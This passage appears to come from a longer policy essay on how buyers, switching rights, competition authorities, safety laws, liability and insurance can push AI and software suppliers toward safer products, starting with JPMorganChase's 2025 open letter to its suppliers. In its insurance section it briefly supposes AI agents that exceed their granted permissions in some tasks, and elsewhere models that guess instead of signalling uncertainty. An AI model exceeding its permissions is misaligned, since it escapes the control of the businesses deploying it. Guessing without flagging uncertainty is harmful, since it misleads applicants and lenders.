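In April 2025, JPMorganChase tried to change its software suppliers' behaviour with a public letter to all of them. In *An open letter to third-party suppliers*, the bank's chief information security officer, Opet (2025), argued that competition had led software companies to put new features ahead of security. Customers often had little choice, because suppliers sold many products only as online services. Over three years, the bank had dealt with security incidents at its suppliers and had cut off some suppliers that attackers had compromised.

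Opet asked suppliers to make their products secure by default and to provide continuous evidence that their protections worked, instead of relying on annual compliance checks. Such evidence would make security easier to verify, and so easier to require in a contract. Opet also worried about how software services, including AI agents, connect directly to a company's internal systems. He urged other customers to reject these connections until suppliers offered something better.

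Shashoua (2025) reports in *Third-Party Risk Alarm* that the letter caused a stir at the RSA Conference, one of the largest cybersecurity gatherings, and well beyond it. That December, JPMorgan published a new version of its minimum requirements for suppliers. The bank revises these periodically, so the update isn't evidence that the letter worked. Neither the update nor the publicity shows that any supplier changed a product.

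One bank's refusal to buy may matter little to a supplier with thousands of customers. A public letter can help other buyers make the same demand at the same time, as the browser makers did with SHA-1. But Opet's letter set no common deadline or test. If only one bank followed his advice, it would have to do without useful software that its competitors kept using.

The letter was about security, which banks have strong reasons to want. A similar letter about models that wrongly reject mortgage applicants would probably get fewer signatures, because the banks wouldn't bear most of the harm.

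### Rights to switch suppliers

Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has given customers of cloud services a legal right to end a contract early to switch providers. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the provider can demand no more than two months' notice, the move should normally take at most 30 days, and the customer then has at least 30 days to retrieve its data.

DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, explains that providers can still charge a penalty for leaving early if they disclosed it before the customer signed. From 12 January 2027, they can't charge for the switch itself. A business that pays for a model by use, with no minimum term, gains little from the right to terminate, but one that has promised to spend $2 million a year for three years could gain much more, depending on the penalty.

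It isn't settled how far these rules apply to AI models. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 Questions About the EU Data Act* says they cover services that provide on-demand network access to shared computing resources that can be scaled up quickly. A standard hosted model seems to qualify, since customers share the supplier's computers and can increase their use at will. But not all online software does, and Michalsons warns that highly customised services may need separate analysis, so a claims-handling package with a model inside it is a harder case than direct access to the model. A multinational that buys centrally from outside the EU may also find it harder to rely on the rules, because it can matter which company signs the contract.

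Even if the rules apply, they deal with only part of the cost of leaving. The claims office would have to spend $200,000 to change supplier, and none of that is a fee charged by the old supplier. The office could probably take its own data, but providers can exclude some material to protect their trade secrets. The Data Act also doesn't address behaviour lock-in.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act gives banks and insurers another reason to prepare. According to A-Team Insight, it requires exit strategies with a transition period for moving to another provider or bringing the work in-house, so firms have to think about leaving before they want to. But a written plan is much less useful than a trial, because an insurer that has never run its claims on another model won't know what will break.

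Competition authorities have examined a related problem, the difficulty of switching cloud providers. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported that partnerships between big cloud companies and AI developers could make it harder for those developers to switch. In July 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch provider each year, and recommended a closer investigation of Amazon and Microsoft. Such inquiries can lead to lower fees or fairer contract terms. They are less suited to fixing a model that guesses instead of indicating uncertainty, since a supplier can face strong competition and still sell such a model.

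### Rules that do not depend on buyers

Giving buyers more power may not help when the harm falls on other people. A safety law can instead require every supplier to meet the same standard, so that customers can't avoid a safeguard by switching to a rival. Some existing laws focus on disclosure. As Xu and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act requires documentation from makers of general-purpose models, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Disclosure gives regulators and buyers more information, but it doesn't by itself make a model abstain.

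A law that required "appropriate" abstention would face the same difficulty as a contract. Regulators would have to decide which questions a model should decline and how to test whether it does. Rules for particular uses are easier to write, such as one requiring a lender to have a person review any application with missing documents. Such a rule also applies directly to the lender's process, where behaviour lock-in occurs.

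Liability makes somebody pay after harm has occurred. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member countries have until 9 December 2026 to put into national law, treats software as a product. When defective software injures people or damages their property, they can seek compensation without proving that its maker was negligent. In some technically complex cases, a court can presume that the product was defective, which eases the problem that its quality is hard to verify. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a wrongly rejected mortgage applicant would need to rely on another law.

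Insurers can turn a company's liability risk into a visible yearly cost. An insurer could charge the lender less if people reviewed its doubtful applications, or refuse to cover an agent that can make unlimited payments. Insurers already have reason to care about their customers' suppliers. CeFPro Connect cites figures from the cyber insurer Resilience in which third-party risks accounted for 31% of claims in 2024.

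An insurer can also see patterns that a single buyer can't. In the earlier example, a buyer couldn't reliably tell an agent that exceeded its permissions about ten times in 100,000 tasks from one that did so about five times. An insurer covering 20 such buyers of each agent would expect about 200 incidents with the first and 100 with the second, and a difference that large would almost certainly not be due to chance. If buyers reported their incidents, the insurer could then charge more to cover those using the first agent.

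Insurance has its own weakness when many businesses use the same model. One faulty update could cause losses at every insured lender in the same week, whereas a fire at one office doesn't usually start fires at others. An insurer might respond by excluding AI losses from its policies. That would encourage some lenders to be careful, but it could also leave people who were harmed with nobody able to pay them.

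Businesses that depend on the current behaviour may also lobby against all of these measures. Suppose a rule on doubtful applications would cost each of 200 lenders $500,000, or $100 million in total, and save 150,000 applicants $1,000 each, or $150 million. The rule would be worthwhile overall, but each lender would have good reason to pay for a lobbyist, while few applicants would know that the rule affected them.

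Companies may oppose a rule because it is flawed, not just to preserve a bad process. In the GSA case, suppliers and independent critics both objected to a requirement for "unbiased AI principles", which Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, called unworkable. GSA removed most of that language but kept the duty to report weaker safeguards. The lenders might likewise be right that a proposed rule would send too many harmless applications to human reviewers.

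A government can reduce the opposition by announcing a rule early and giving businesses time to adapt. If lenders can add a review step when they next replace their software, the cost for each lender might fall from $500,000 to $100,000. Lenders that have already added one may even support the rule, because it would impose the same cost on their competitors. But a long delay leaves applicants unprotected, and lenders that expect to get the deadline postponed have little reason to start work.
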